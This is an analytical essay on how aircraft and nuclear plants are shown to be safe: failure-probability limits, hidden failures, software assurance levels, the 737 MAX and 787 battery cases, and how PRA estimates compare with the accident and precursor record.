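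Fault trees multiply probabilities on the assumption that failures are independent. Common-cause analysis tests that assumption in three ways:

- Zonal safety analysis examines everything installed in one part of the airplane, where a fault in one system could damage its neighbors.
- Particular risk analysis deals with outside events such as fires, bird strikes, burst tires and lightning.
- Common mode analysis looks for errors in specification, design, manufacturing or maintenance that could disable several backups together.

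Analysts generally assume that an outside event such as a bird strike happens, without assigning it a probability, and study what it would damage. Finally, the applicant combines the assessments of individual systems, because failures that are minor or major separately can be catastrophic together.

The rules are much less cautious about pilots. If a warning is recognizable and the response does not overload the crew, the applicant may assume that the pilots respond correctly. The applicant must consult pilots and human factors specialists, and may need simulator tests, but the probability of pilot error is then effectively set to zero in the calculation. The Reactor Safety Study at least tried to estimate human error, and Three Mile Island is a strong reason not to assume that a trained crew will respond correctly.

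After battery failures on the Boeing 787, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, recommended in 2014 that applicants fully justify their assumptions and data. The FAA told them to do so in its 2024 circular. Vincent wants regulators to go further. He points out that nobody systematically checks whether the assumptions remain valid throughout an airplane's working life, and that when people do revisit the original assessment, it is often because of an accident. Modern airplanes could supply enough data to check the assumptions continuously.

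### Two channels, one of which can fail unnoticed

Suppose that two channels perform the same function and that losing both would be catastrophic. Each channel fails once per 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the failures are independent. If both channels are working at the start of a one-hour flight, the probability that both fail during it is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰.

Suppose a system has two independent channels, each with a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing per hour, and losing both is catastrophic. On a one-hour flight, the probability of losing both is 10⁻¹⁰, ten times lower than the limit. On a ten-hour flight, each channel has a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing, so the probability of losing both is 10⁻⁸ per flight, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, which only just meets the limit.

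Longer flights also lower the hourly figure for a fault that matters only at landing. To avoid this, the FAA tells applicants in the 2024 circular to divide such a fault's probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight lasts.

Now suppose that one of the channels is a standby that gives no sign when it fails, and that mechanics test it every 1,000 hours. Right after a test, it almost certainly works. Just before the next test, the probability that it has failed is about 1,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.01. The average over the whole interval is about 0.005. The average rate at which the airplane loses both channels is therefore

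10⁻⁵ × 0.005 = 5×10⁻⁸ per hour,

or 50 times the limit. Both channels are exactly as reliable as before, but the airplane can now fly for hundreds of hours with a failure that nobody knows about.

To meet the limit through testing alone, mechanics would have to test the standby every 20 hours. A monitor that immediately alerts the crew when the standby fails would usually be better, provided that the monitor works. When such monitors are practical, the FAA prefers them to periodic checks.

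### The 2024 rule on hidden failures

Hidden failures were the main reason for the FAA's 2024 rule. Previously, the agency could certify an airplane even if a hidden failure would leave it one further failure away from catastrophe, as long as the average probability of catastrophe was low enough. Applicants must now eliminate dangerous hidden failures where practical and otherwise minimize how long they last, unless the system would meet its probability limits even with the hidden failure already present.

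The FAA sets stricter conditions where two failures would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. In addition to meeting the 10⁻⁹ limit, the applicant must show that:

- it is impractical to make the system more tolerant of faults, for example with another backup or a monitor;
- once a hidden failure has happened, the probability of the catastrophe is no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour;
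- the combined probability of the hidden failures that could join with any one further failure is no more than one in 1,000.

The average alone doesn't guarantee this. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden failure occurs at a rate of 4×10⁻⁶ per hour and can last for 1,000 hours, so the probability that it is present reaches 0.004. A second failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The combined rate is 4×10⁻¹⁰ per hour, well within the limit of 10⁻⁹. Yet just before a check for the hidden failure, about four airplanes in every 1,000 would be one failure away from a catastrophe. The design fails because the probability of the hidden failure being present exceeds the limit of one in 1,000.

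An applicant also can't use the full allowance for both failures, because one in 1,000 multiplied by 10⁻⁵ per hour is 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit for a catastrophic condition. In the two-channel example, testing every 100 hours would meet the one-in-1,000 requirement, but meeting the 10⁻⁹ limit would still require a test every 20 hours.

The loss of Lauda Air Flight 004 shows why the FAA wants applicants to consider another backup first. The accident involved a thrust reverser, a device that redirects an engine's thrust to slow the airplane after landing. It resulted from a hidden failure combined with a second one. The remedy was a third lock on the reverser system, so that three failures would have to coincide instead of two.

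Some hidden problems can be found only by inspection. In January 2000, an Alaska Airlines jet crashed off California, killing all 88 people aboard, after a poorly lubricated part of its tail controls wore out and failed. The 2024 rule requires applicants to include in the airplane's official limitations the maintenance tasks that their safety assessment depends on.

The rule changed practice less than this may suggest. Europe had adopted very similar requirements in 2020, and manufacturers generally wanted approval from both authorities, so the FAA expected little or no added cost. The agency had also proposed applying the limit of one in 1,000 much more widely. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, objected that this would cover hidden failures that were dangerous only when combined with three or four others. The FAA moved the broader limit to its circular, where it became one way to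 comply. This seems reasonable if the remaining protections are independent.

### Why a single failure may not be catastrophic

The FAA normally does not accept a single failure that would be catastrophic, however small its calculated probability. This deterministic rule compensates for a weakness in the probabilistic one, which is that nobody can check such low failure rates by testing. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a valve whose failure would destroy the airplane fails only once in a billion hours. Testing that claim with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. If the design has two valves and either is enough, each can fail once per 100,000 hours and the pair will still meet the limit on a one-hour flight. Testing that rate takes only about 300,000 hours without a failure, but the calculation for the pair also assumes that the valves fail independently.

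The rule's wording disappeared from the general regulation by accident in 1970, but manufacturers kept following it, and the 2024 rule restored it. During that rulemaking, Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator wanted to exclude single failures that an applicant had shown to be extremely improbable from a related rule on how system failures affect the airplane's structure. Boeing wanted to keep them in, and the FAA did so because it thought excluding them would reduce safety.

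One exception lets an applicant disregard a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree would not happen, but the applicant may not use a probability calculation to show this. Another covers certain systems that protect against rare outside events, such as a fire in the cargo compartment. The FAA lets applicants assume 3.5×10⁻⁸ cargo fires per flight hour. At that rate, a fire protection system could be out of order almost 3% of the time, and the combination of a fire and a failed system would still meet the 10⁻⁹ limit. The FAA therefore says that any single failure that disables the protection should meet the limit for major failure conditions, about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

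The FAA has largely stopped using probability to regulate jammed flight controls. Applicants had generally been unable to show that jams were extremely improbable, so they must now assume that one happens and show that the airplane can still land safely. The exception is a jam just before touchdown, when there is too little time and height to demonstrate a recovery, so the applicant must instead minimize the risk as far as practical.

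### United Airlines Flight 232

On July 19, 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart in cruise flight. According to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, parts thrown from the engine's fan rotor led to the loss of all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls. The crew struggled to control the airplane, which crashed during an attempted landing at Sioux City, Iowa. The NTSB counted 111 deaths among the 296 people aboard.

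Three hydraulic systems protect very well against separate leaks or broken pumps. If, to use invented numbers, each system fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, the probability of losing all three in a one-hour flight is 10⁻¹², a thousandth of the limit. But if an engine breaks up and disables all three once in 100 million hours, the true rate is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, 10,000 times the calculated rate. The backup generators at Fukushima Daiichi were similarly vulnerable to a flood.

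The pilot James Albright argues in *case study united airlines 232* that the NTSB was wrong to single out United's maintenance for failing to detect the coming engine failure. He blames the FAA's certification philosophy, because an engine failure should not have disabled all three hydraulic systems. The rule for engine installations at the time prohibited dangerous single failures but exempted structural parts whose failure was extremely remote. Better inspection might have saved this airplane, so maintenance was also a cause. But Albright's criticism matters more for certification, because good inspections make an engine breakup less likely without making the hydraulic systems more independent.

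The FAA's 2024 rule still exempts uncontained engine failures, in which fragments escape the engine casing, from both the 10⁻⁹ limit and the general ban on catastrophic single failures. Separate rules for engines and their installation cover these failures. The exemption probably exists because fragments can fly in many directions and designers may be unable to protect every vital part. It means an applicant can meet the 10⁻⁹ limit without counting the kind of failure that disabled all three of the DC-10's hydraulic systems.

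## Design errors and software: what aviation controls by process

Software is a larger exception to the billion-hour limit than engine breakups are. A fault tree for a flight computer includes failure rates for its chips and power supply, but none for its software. The FAA explained in 1988 that "it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that may remain after development and testing.

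Code does not wear out or break at random as chips do. Like the backup pump that could not start at low voltage, a program with an error works correctly until the conditions that trigger the error arise, and it fails every time they occur. Its failure rate is in principle how often those conditions occur in service, but nobody can estimate that rate without knowing what the error is. Testing also cannot demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours.

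Backups also help less with software, because two computers that run the same program contain the same errors and can fail at the same moment. A manufacturer can have separate teams write different programs for the two computers. This guards against one programmer's mistake, but both teams may correctly implement the same wrong requirement.

### From severity to assurance level

For software, the FAA relies on development assurance instead of a failure rate. The functional hazard assessment assigns each failure condition a class. That class determines the development assurance level of the function and its software, and the level determines how much work the company must do to find and correct errors.

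Industry standards describe the development process. ARP4754B, from the engineering society SAE International, covers the aircraft and its systems, including how to check that their requirements are complete and correct. DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, covers the software. The FAA accepts both standards as a way to comply with its rules, but applicants may propose other ways.

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives in DO-178B | What the tests must exercise |
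|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | Each condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 57 | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | 28 | The main requirements only |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

The counts are from Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) and describe the 1992 edition. RTCA completed DO-178C in 2011. It added some objectives and dropped others, according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), but kept the same scheme.

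An objective states what a company must achieve and leaves the technique open. *Explicate ’78*, written for the FAA by NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018), reconstructs the reasoning behind the objectives. It finds that everything level A adds to level B concerns confidence. Level A requires more of the checks to be done by someone other than the author, and more thorough evidence that the tests exercised the code.

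### One level A function

Suppose that a computer turns the pilot's control movements into movements of the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. With invented details, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Analysts find that a large elevator movement at high speed could break up the airplane. That is catastrophic, so the function is level A.
2. Systems engineers write a requirement: above 250 knots with the flaps retracted, the software must limit the elevators to 5 degrees. Under ARP4754B, they must also show that this is the right requirement, for example with simulations.
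3. The software team breaks it into more detailed requirements and links each one to the requirement it came from. Some details have no such source, such as how many times a second the software reads the airspeed. The team sends these "derived requirements" back to the safety analysts, who look for new hazards.
4. Programmers write the code, and someone else checks it against the detailed requirements. If a piece of code does not trace to any requirement, the team has to explain or remove it.
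5. Testers write tests from the requirements, not from the code. They include abnormal inputs, such as a missing airspeed signal.
6. The testers measure how much of the code these tests exercised.

Step 6 is stricter at higher levels. Suppose the software has to decide whether the airplane is above 250 knots *and* has its flaps retracted. A single test in which both conditions are true would run the limiting code, which is enough for level C. Level B also requires a test in which the decision comes out false, and one with neither condition true is enough. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and," the program would still pass both tests. Level A requires a test in which only the speed condition is true and another in which only the flap condition is true, and either would expose the mistake. For a decision with ten conditions, level A requires at least 11 tests, whereas trying every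 combination would take 1,024.

Rushby points out that the measurement is also a check on the requirements. Tests written from vague requirements will not reach every branch of the code, so the requirements have to be about as detailed as the code. Code that no test reaches may also not belong in the program.

The FAA does not have enough staff to oversee all this, so it approves engineers who work for the manufacturer or its supplier to do much of the oversight. These engineers know the system better than an outsider could, but they also have a conflict of interest.

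### From good process to few failures

The FAA's limit for catastrophic failures is 100 times stricter than its limit for hazardous ones, yet DO-178B set only one more objective for level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, than for level B, whose failure could be hazardous. Rushby calls this a conundrum and asks why more evidence that a program is correct should mean that it fails less often.

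His answer builds on work by Bev Littlewood and other software researchers. A program is "perfect" if it will never cause a dangerous failure, however long it runs. Then

chance of failure ≤ chance that the program is imperfect × chance that an imperfect program fails.

More checking makes a program less likely to be imperfect, and so less likely to fail. According to Rushby, nuclear regulators assume that the software in a reactor's protection system is imperfect and rely on testing to show that its probability of failure is below about 10⁻³ each time the system has to act. Aviation regulators in effect assume that an imperfect program will fail, so they rely entirely on the development process to make imperfection unlikely. Meeting the billion-hour limit this way would require that fewer than one level A program in a billion have a dangerous flaw.

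Rushby doubts that any process is that good. From incidents in which software misbehaved, he suggests that recent aircraft software may fail about once in 10 million hours, or worse. If extensive testing of the whole airplane has brought the second factor down to 10⁻³, the first is about

10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴,

or one flawed program in 10,000. These are rough guesses, and he ignores the difference between failures per hour and failures per use. They are still far more believable than one in a billion, because nobody has written a billion level A programs.

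When he wrote, investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error, and software had prevented many crashes. Accidents in which pilots flew a working airplane into terrain had caused half of all aviation deaths, and improved ground-proximity warnings had largely ended them.

But the record does not show that DO-178B deserves the credit. Companies do not publish their internal error data, so outsiders learn about errors mainly from incident reports. Experienced suppliers, close supervision by the airplane manufacturer and slow-changing designs may have mattered as much. The standard does not settle the question either, because it rarely gives the reasons for its objectives. Holloway and Graydon report that the committee behind DO-178C largely agreed on which objectives were necessary but not on why.

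The incident reports suggest where the process is weak. Rushby found that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. This is good evidence that the checks on code work, but they can only show that the software meets its requirements. In a paper published nine months before the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, Holloway and Graydon warned that following DO-178C may produce a correct implementation of bad requirements, and that the standard also depends on someone else having chosen the right software level.

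### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to compensate. If a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard (DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019)). An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

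Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds. It later extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. In its hazard assessment, Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The Indonesian investigators, quoted by AirInsight, found that this classification did not require Boeing to analyze the failure more rigorously.

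The "major" classification also made it acceptable to depend on one sensor. The airplane had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions. The limit for a major condition is about one in 100,000 flight hours, which a decent sensor might meet by itself. The sensor on the Lion Air airplane was an improperly calibrated replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

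Boeing could classify the failure as "major" because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct it. Following FAA guidance, it allowed them three seconds to respond. The Lion Air crew took longer, and the airline's manuals did not mention MCAS. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing had not examined repeated false activations. According to Aerospace America, Boeing also had not tested the combination of alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

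The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that neither crew had responded as the hazard assessment assumed. It also criticized the FAA for guidance that let applicants make such assumptions without clearly telling them to consider several alerts at once. The Indonesian investigators blamed the single sensor, the assumptions about pilots, poor training and the faulty replacement part. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also describes fragmented oversight of MCAS and a plan to downplay the system.

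### Did the method fail, or Boeing's use of it?

If Boeing had classified an unintended activation as catastrophic, the existing rules would have prohibited the design, because one bad sensor could trigger one. Boeing could therefore have caught the single-sensor problem by applying the existing method correctly, without any new kind of analysis.

The assumption about pilots was a flaw in the method. Boeing took its three-second figure from official guidance, which did not require a test with all the alarms sounding. Three Mile Island had already given regulators reason to doubt that a trained crew would quickly find the one fault that mattered among many alarms.

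Another weakness of the method is that the severity class determines how much analysis a system gets. Boeing assigned MCAS too low a class, so it could skip the analysis most likely to reveal that mistake. More rigorous software development, even to Level A, would not have helped much, because MCAS did what its requirements specified and the function they specified was dangerous.

The FAA's 2024 circular addresses part of this. An applicant that relies on pilots to deal with a failure must now consider what happens if they respond late or not at all, and must not use pilot action as a substitute for good design. These changes are sensible, but they depend on the applicant noticing that its case relies on the pilots.

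### Stable designs and long service

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, doubts that assessment explains why airliners are so reliable. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that no tests or calculations could establish such low failure rates before an airplane enters service. He attributes the reliability mainly to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and learning from failures over a very large number of flight hours.

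Rushby supports much of this. He describes airliners as fundamentally similar, with major innovations 10 or 20 years apart, and says the industry investigates its accidents and incidents conscientiously. The MAX also fits Downer's explanation, because the fatal flaw was in a new function on an old and familiar airplane.

But learning from service does not protect the first people to fly on a new design. The MAX kept flying after the Lion Air crash, and less than five months later the Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 more people. Boeing could have found the dependence on one sensor before either flight by reviewing the design on paper. Experience also improves safety partly through assessment, because investigators' findings become new questions that every later applicant must answer.

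The accident record cannot show how much each contributes, because no airline has flown a comparable fleet of uncertified airplanes. Downer is probably right that the paperwork does not prove a rate of one in a billion. It can still reveal errors, and it matters most when a design changes and past experience no longer fully applies.

### Machine learning

Machine-learning components have little service history and lack the links from requirements to code on which DO-178C depends. Engineers train them on examples, and the result may be a neural network with millions of parameters, none of which anyone can trace to a particular requirement. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions uses such as helping pilots see in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path.

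Measuring test coverage does not help much either. A typical network runs nearly the same instructions for every image, so testing it on one photograph of a runway could run almost all of the code but show very little about how the network responds to a runway in fog.

SAE International and EUROCAE, a European standards body, set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Its first report concluded that existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. The committee has since been writing a standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, when the committee expected to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026 it was still a draft, with a target date of December 31 (EUROCAE's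 *WG-114*).

The regulators are also addressing AI in stages. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in use. That same year, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, but not for more autonomous systems. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

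The committee has so far focused mainly on supervised learning, in which engineers train a component on examples with known answers. It has left reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, to a separate report, due in June 2027, on what the standard would lack. Its work program does not mention frontier AI, which has too wide a range of uses for anyone to list its functions and give each a severity class.

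## Predicted accident rates against the record

Regulators have used calculated accident rates for about half a century, long enough to compare some of them with the record. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Accidents have destroyed or badly damaged five of their cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That is about one core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700 if Fukushima counts as a single accident.

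PRAs give lower figures. Siu and colleagues at the NRC found recent estimates for 61 American reactors that covered internal failures and outside events such as earthquakes. The estimates ranged from about one in 250,000 to one in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a median of about one in 20,000. The worldwide historical rate is therefore three to five times the American median.

Bad luck could explain a gap of that size, depending on how one counts. The table shows how likely the record would be if every reactor had the same accident rate and accidents happened independently.

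| Assumed rate per reactor-year | Expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.0002% |

If Fukushima's three meltdowns count as one accident, the total is three, and a true rate of one in 20,000 is unlikely but possible. Counting them separately brings the total to five and makes that rate very hard to believe, but the meltdowns had one cause, so treating them as independent overstates the evidence. A worldwide average of one in 100,000 looks wrong with either total.

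### What counts as an accident

Siu and colleagues compare several estimates like these made after Fukushima, which differ by a factor of about 20. Cochran (2011) counted 11 damaged reactors in 14,400 reactor-years, or one per 1,300. His list included an experimental sodium-cooled reactor in California and early gas-cooled reactors in Britain and France. He made a separate estimate for boiling-water reactors with the two older types of GE containment. All three damaged Fukushima reactors were in that group, which had only 1,900 reactor-years of experience, so the rate came to about one per 600.

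Kaiser (2012) counted Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one accident each and estimated a rate of about one per 5,000 reactor-years, with a 95% confidence interval from one in 1,600 to one in 23,000. Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012) reached the same figure with a different method. They counted only accidents with the highest international severity rating, which excluded Three Mile Island, but counted Fukushima three times, then lowered the result slightly because they thought it was biased upward.

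The NRC rejects such averages as a basis for regulation because they treat all reactors as interchangeable and unchanged over time, although plants differ greatly and owners have made many improvements after accidents. Risk estimates in American PRAs differ by a factor of 20 for boiling-water reactors alone. The objection is sound, within limits. Chernobyl had a Soviet design unlike any American power reactor, so its accident provides little evidence about the risk at a plant in Ohio.

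However, if the industry could always answer that the plant was different or that owners had since fixed the problem, no accident could ever count as evidence against a PRA. Siu and colleagues also write that "PRAs do not make predictions," and compare a PRA to stating the odds for a roll of two dice. It would take a long series of rolls to refute those odds. The NRC compares core damage frequencies with numerical limits, so it matters whether the frequencies are roughly right. Siu and colleagues concede that a large gap between the global averages and PRA results can usefully prompt analysts to reexamine their methods.

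Using only American experience avoids the problem of foreign designs but leaves very little data. By the mid-2010s, American water-cooled plants had one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years. The 90% uncertainty range for the rate is one in 100,000 to one in 1,250 per reactor-year, which includes nearly every recent PRA estimate. The roughly 3,400 reactor-years after Three Mile Island without another such accident are also too few to determine the rate. The chance of no accident in that period would be 84% if the true rate were one in 20,000, and still 43% if it were one in 4,000. Confirming a rate of one in 20,000 with 95% confidence would take 60,000 accident-free reactor-years, or more than 600 years for a fleet of 95 reactors.

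### Accidents that nearly happened

Near misses are much more common than meltdowns, so they provide more data. A precursor is an event that could have been part of a sequence leading to core damage, such as a loss of outside power or a backup pump failure that went unnoticed for weeks. The Lewis review recommended analyzing such events with the methods of the Reactor Safety Study, and the NRC began a program to do so in 1979.

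The Accident Sequence Precursor program's first results appeared in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The study screened about 19,400 plant reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 closely, and identified 169 precursors, 52 of them significant. It also estimated the probability that each precursor would have led to severe core damage.

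With invented numbers, suppose a backup cooling system was out of order for a tenth of a year without anyone knowing. If the plant loses its normal cooling once a year and the last remaining system fails once in 100 demands, the probability of core damage during that period was

0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001.

Three Mile Island has a probability of one because the damage happened. The analyst can then combine the probabilities and divide by the reactor-years to get a rate.

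Minarick and Kukielka put this rate between 1.7 and 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, which is 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for core melt. But many of the inputs, such as how often outside power fails or a safety system does not start, agreed with the earlier study within a factor of ten. In *Interim Research Information Letter 136, Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, Minogue (1983), then the NRC's director of research, attributes much of the difference between such results and PRAs to common-cause failures and subtle interactions between systems, which PRAs could not yet model.

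Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half of the estimated rate. The study's preface raised the question of whether, in early 1979, such an accident should have been expected every four years or every hundred. It suggested that the estimate could be too low by a factor of two or three or too high by a factor of 10 to 100.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, concluded that Minarick and Kukielka's estimated rate was 30 times too high. Its reviewers thought the study gave operators too little credit for improvising and used event trees that did not match the equipment in real plants. They also allowed for improvements made since the accidents, and added operating time up to 1982 but no precursors from the later years, which automatically lowers the rate. After considering all the reviews, Minarick and Kukielka's team reduced its estimate by only about a quarter.

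The PRAs of the time averaged about one in 3,300, and Minogue thought the precursor results were consistent with them if one excluded the three worst events. These were Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire, and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California in which the plant lost many of its instruments. He assumed that the improvements made afterward would prevent similar events.

That assumption was partly wrong. In June 1985, the Davis-Besse plant lost both its main and its emergency feedwater, and its relief valve stuck open again. According to *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay on Wellock's history of nuclear risk, there were 12 equipment malfunctions, and operators had to run to locked basement rooms to restart the emergency pumps by hand. The operators prevented core damage, so the improvements may have helped, but they had not eliminated this kind of event.

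### What the precursor program shows now

The NRC still runs the program. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event generally counts as a precursor if it carried at least a one-in-a-million probability of core damage. A precursor is "important" at one in 10,000 and "significant" at one in 1,000. An earlier NRC annual report gave 149 precursors in a decade and dated the last significant one to 2002, when inspectors found several problems at once at the Davis-Besse plant.

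The count has since fallen by half. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 through 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Within that decade, however, neither the overall rate of precursors nor their total risk shows a statistically significant trend. Precursors at boiling-water reactors became less common, but those involving emergency diesel generators increased, with 16 from 2022 through 2024, equal to the highest three-year total on record for that type.

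Hunter takes the lack of any significant increase as evidence that plant owners and the NRC are managing risk effectively, but this evidence is fairly weak. Two losses of outside power account for about 65% of the total risk from all 74 events, so one more event like them could change the result. A test based on so few serious events would also miss a moderate increase.

A deeper limitation is that, although the events are real, the NRC still has to calculate the probability of the remaining steps to core damage, using either its own PRA models or risk evaluations of inspection findings. If the models omit a connection between two backup systems, they will make a near miss look safer than it was. *Your Book Review* credits PRA with much of the fall in the rate of nuclear "events", which dropped more than fourfold after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But training and control rooms also improved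 during that period, and the rate alone doesn't show how much of the fall was due to PRA.

### Different analysts, the same system

Some of the uncertainty comes from the analysts. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in a series of benchmark exercises. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* describes the second, in which ten teams analyzed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. Each team had to identify, model and quantify failures that were not independent. Because all the teams had the same plant and the same set of problems, any difference between their answers would come from their methods and judgment. The organizers hoped eventually to agree on standard procedures.

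The argument over American precursors was a similar test, though an unplanned one. Two teams of specialists studied largely the same events, and their estimates differed by a factor of 30. Even analysts who accept the same probability for every precursor can combine those probabilities differently. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares four formulas for turning the precursors of 1990 to 1993 into a yearly rate of core damage.

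The NRC has since built its own risk model of every American plant, and Garrick reports that its staff compare the results with the owners' PRAs. When the two disagree, either the NRC revises its model or the difference becomes a technical issue to resolve. This comparison is a useful check on careless assumptions, but less so on mistakes that both teams make, because they have similar training and often use the same data.

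### The Boeing 787 batteries

Errors in predicted failure rates can show up much sooner in aviation, because a fleet accumulates flight hours quickly. Before the Boeing 787 entered service, Boeing estimated that its lithium-ion batteries would vent, releasing hot gas or smoke, less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, batteries vented on two airplanes within ten days, when the fleet had flown only about 52,000 hours.

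At the predicted rate, the expected number of events in that time was 0.0052, and the chance of two or more was about one in 74,000. The observed rate was nearly 400 times the prediction. Two events are too few to determine the true rate, but even the lower 95% confidence bound is about 70 times Boeing's figure. No reasonable way of counting removes this difference, though one might for reactors.

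The NTSB investigated the first event and found that a short circuit inside one cell had overheated it and that the heat had spread to the other cells. In its safety assessment, Boeing had not considered the most severe effects of such a short circuit, so more precise data on the failures it did consider would not have corrected the estimate. After regulators grounded the fleet, Boeing added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a steel enclosure that vents outside the airplane. These changes made the airplane's safety less dependent on predicting how often a cell would fail.

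### Airliner accident rates

Airliners as a whole have done much better. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about 7×10⁻⁸ per flight hour if a flight averages about two and a half hours. That rate covers all causes, yet it is below the 10⁻⁷ that British regulators had allowed for aircraft systems alone. If systems still caused a tenth of fatal accidents, as those regulators assumed, they would account for about 7×10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

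This is good evidence that certified airliners meet the overall target. It cannot confirm the limit of 10⁻⁹ for each catastrophic failure condition, because the world's airlines fly only about 100 million hours a year, across many aircraft types. The average also comes mostly from mature designs, so it may understate the risk on new ones. The 787 batteries failed within 15 months of the airplane's first commercial flight, and both 737 MAX crashes happened within two years after that model entered service.

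### Is PRA better at ranking weaknesses?

Many defenders of PRA, like the Lewis reviewers, trust its ranking of weaknesses more than its estimates of total risk. Garrick, who directed some of the first studies for plant owners, compares it to a microscope for finding what can go wrong. At one plant, a PRA showed that an earthquake could make two neighboring buildings collide and bring down the main control building. A simple structural change nearly eliminated the problem. At another, a PRA found that the controls for three diesel generators and their fuel pumps made one generator depend on the other two.

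Engineers can fix such faults without an accurate accident rate, but they cannot confirm from the record how much safer the plant became, because the reported improvement is a reduction in the *calculated* core damage frequency. The same problem arises when owners use a ranking to reject a precaution. In PRAs for the Zion and Indian Point plants in the early 1980s, several expensive additions, including a filtered containment vent, barely reduced the estimated risk, and the owners did not have to install them. Neither plant later had an accident that could test this conclusion.

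Precursors provide a better test. Minogue considered the program most reliable for finding the most serious events and least reliable for estimating core damage frequency. The eight most serious precursors of 1980 and 1981 included unusual failures and interactions, but all belonged to classes of accident that PRAs had already identified, which supports using PRA to choose where to look.

The three worst events of the 1970s give a more mixed result. The Reactor Safety Study's ranking fits Three Mile Island but not the Browns Ferry fire, since the study had judged that fires added almost nothing to the risk. At Rancho Seco, a loss of instruments led the reactor to cool too quickly, which can crack a steel vessel still under pressure. Minogue thought this was arguably a new class of accident that no PRA, including the Reactor Safety Study, had covered.

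## What each method assumes can be known about failure

Every method of showing that a plant or aircraft is safe requires people to know certain things about failure in advance. More careful calculations for the accidents already listed in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) would not have revealed the kind that happened at Rancho Seco.

| Method | What people must know in advance | Where they knew it | Where they did not |
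|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding | The worst case, and that surviving it covers the rest | How strong the containment at Three Mile Island had to be | The height of the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi |
| PRA | The important accident sequences, the links between failures, and the failure rates of parts | The importance of small leaks, in 1975 | The flood that disabled Fukushima's backup power |
| Aviation | How severe each failure would be, and that careful work keeps design errors rare | How to find programming errors in flight software | The severity of a false MCAS activation on the 737 MAX |
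| All three | That hazards do not adapt to the defenses | Earthquakes and worn valves | Sabotage |

### Bounding the worst case

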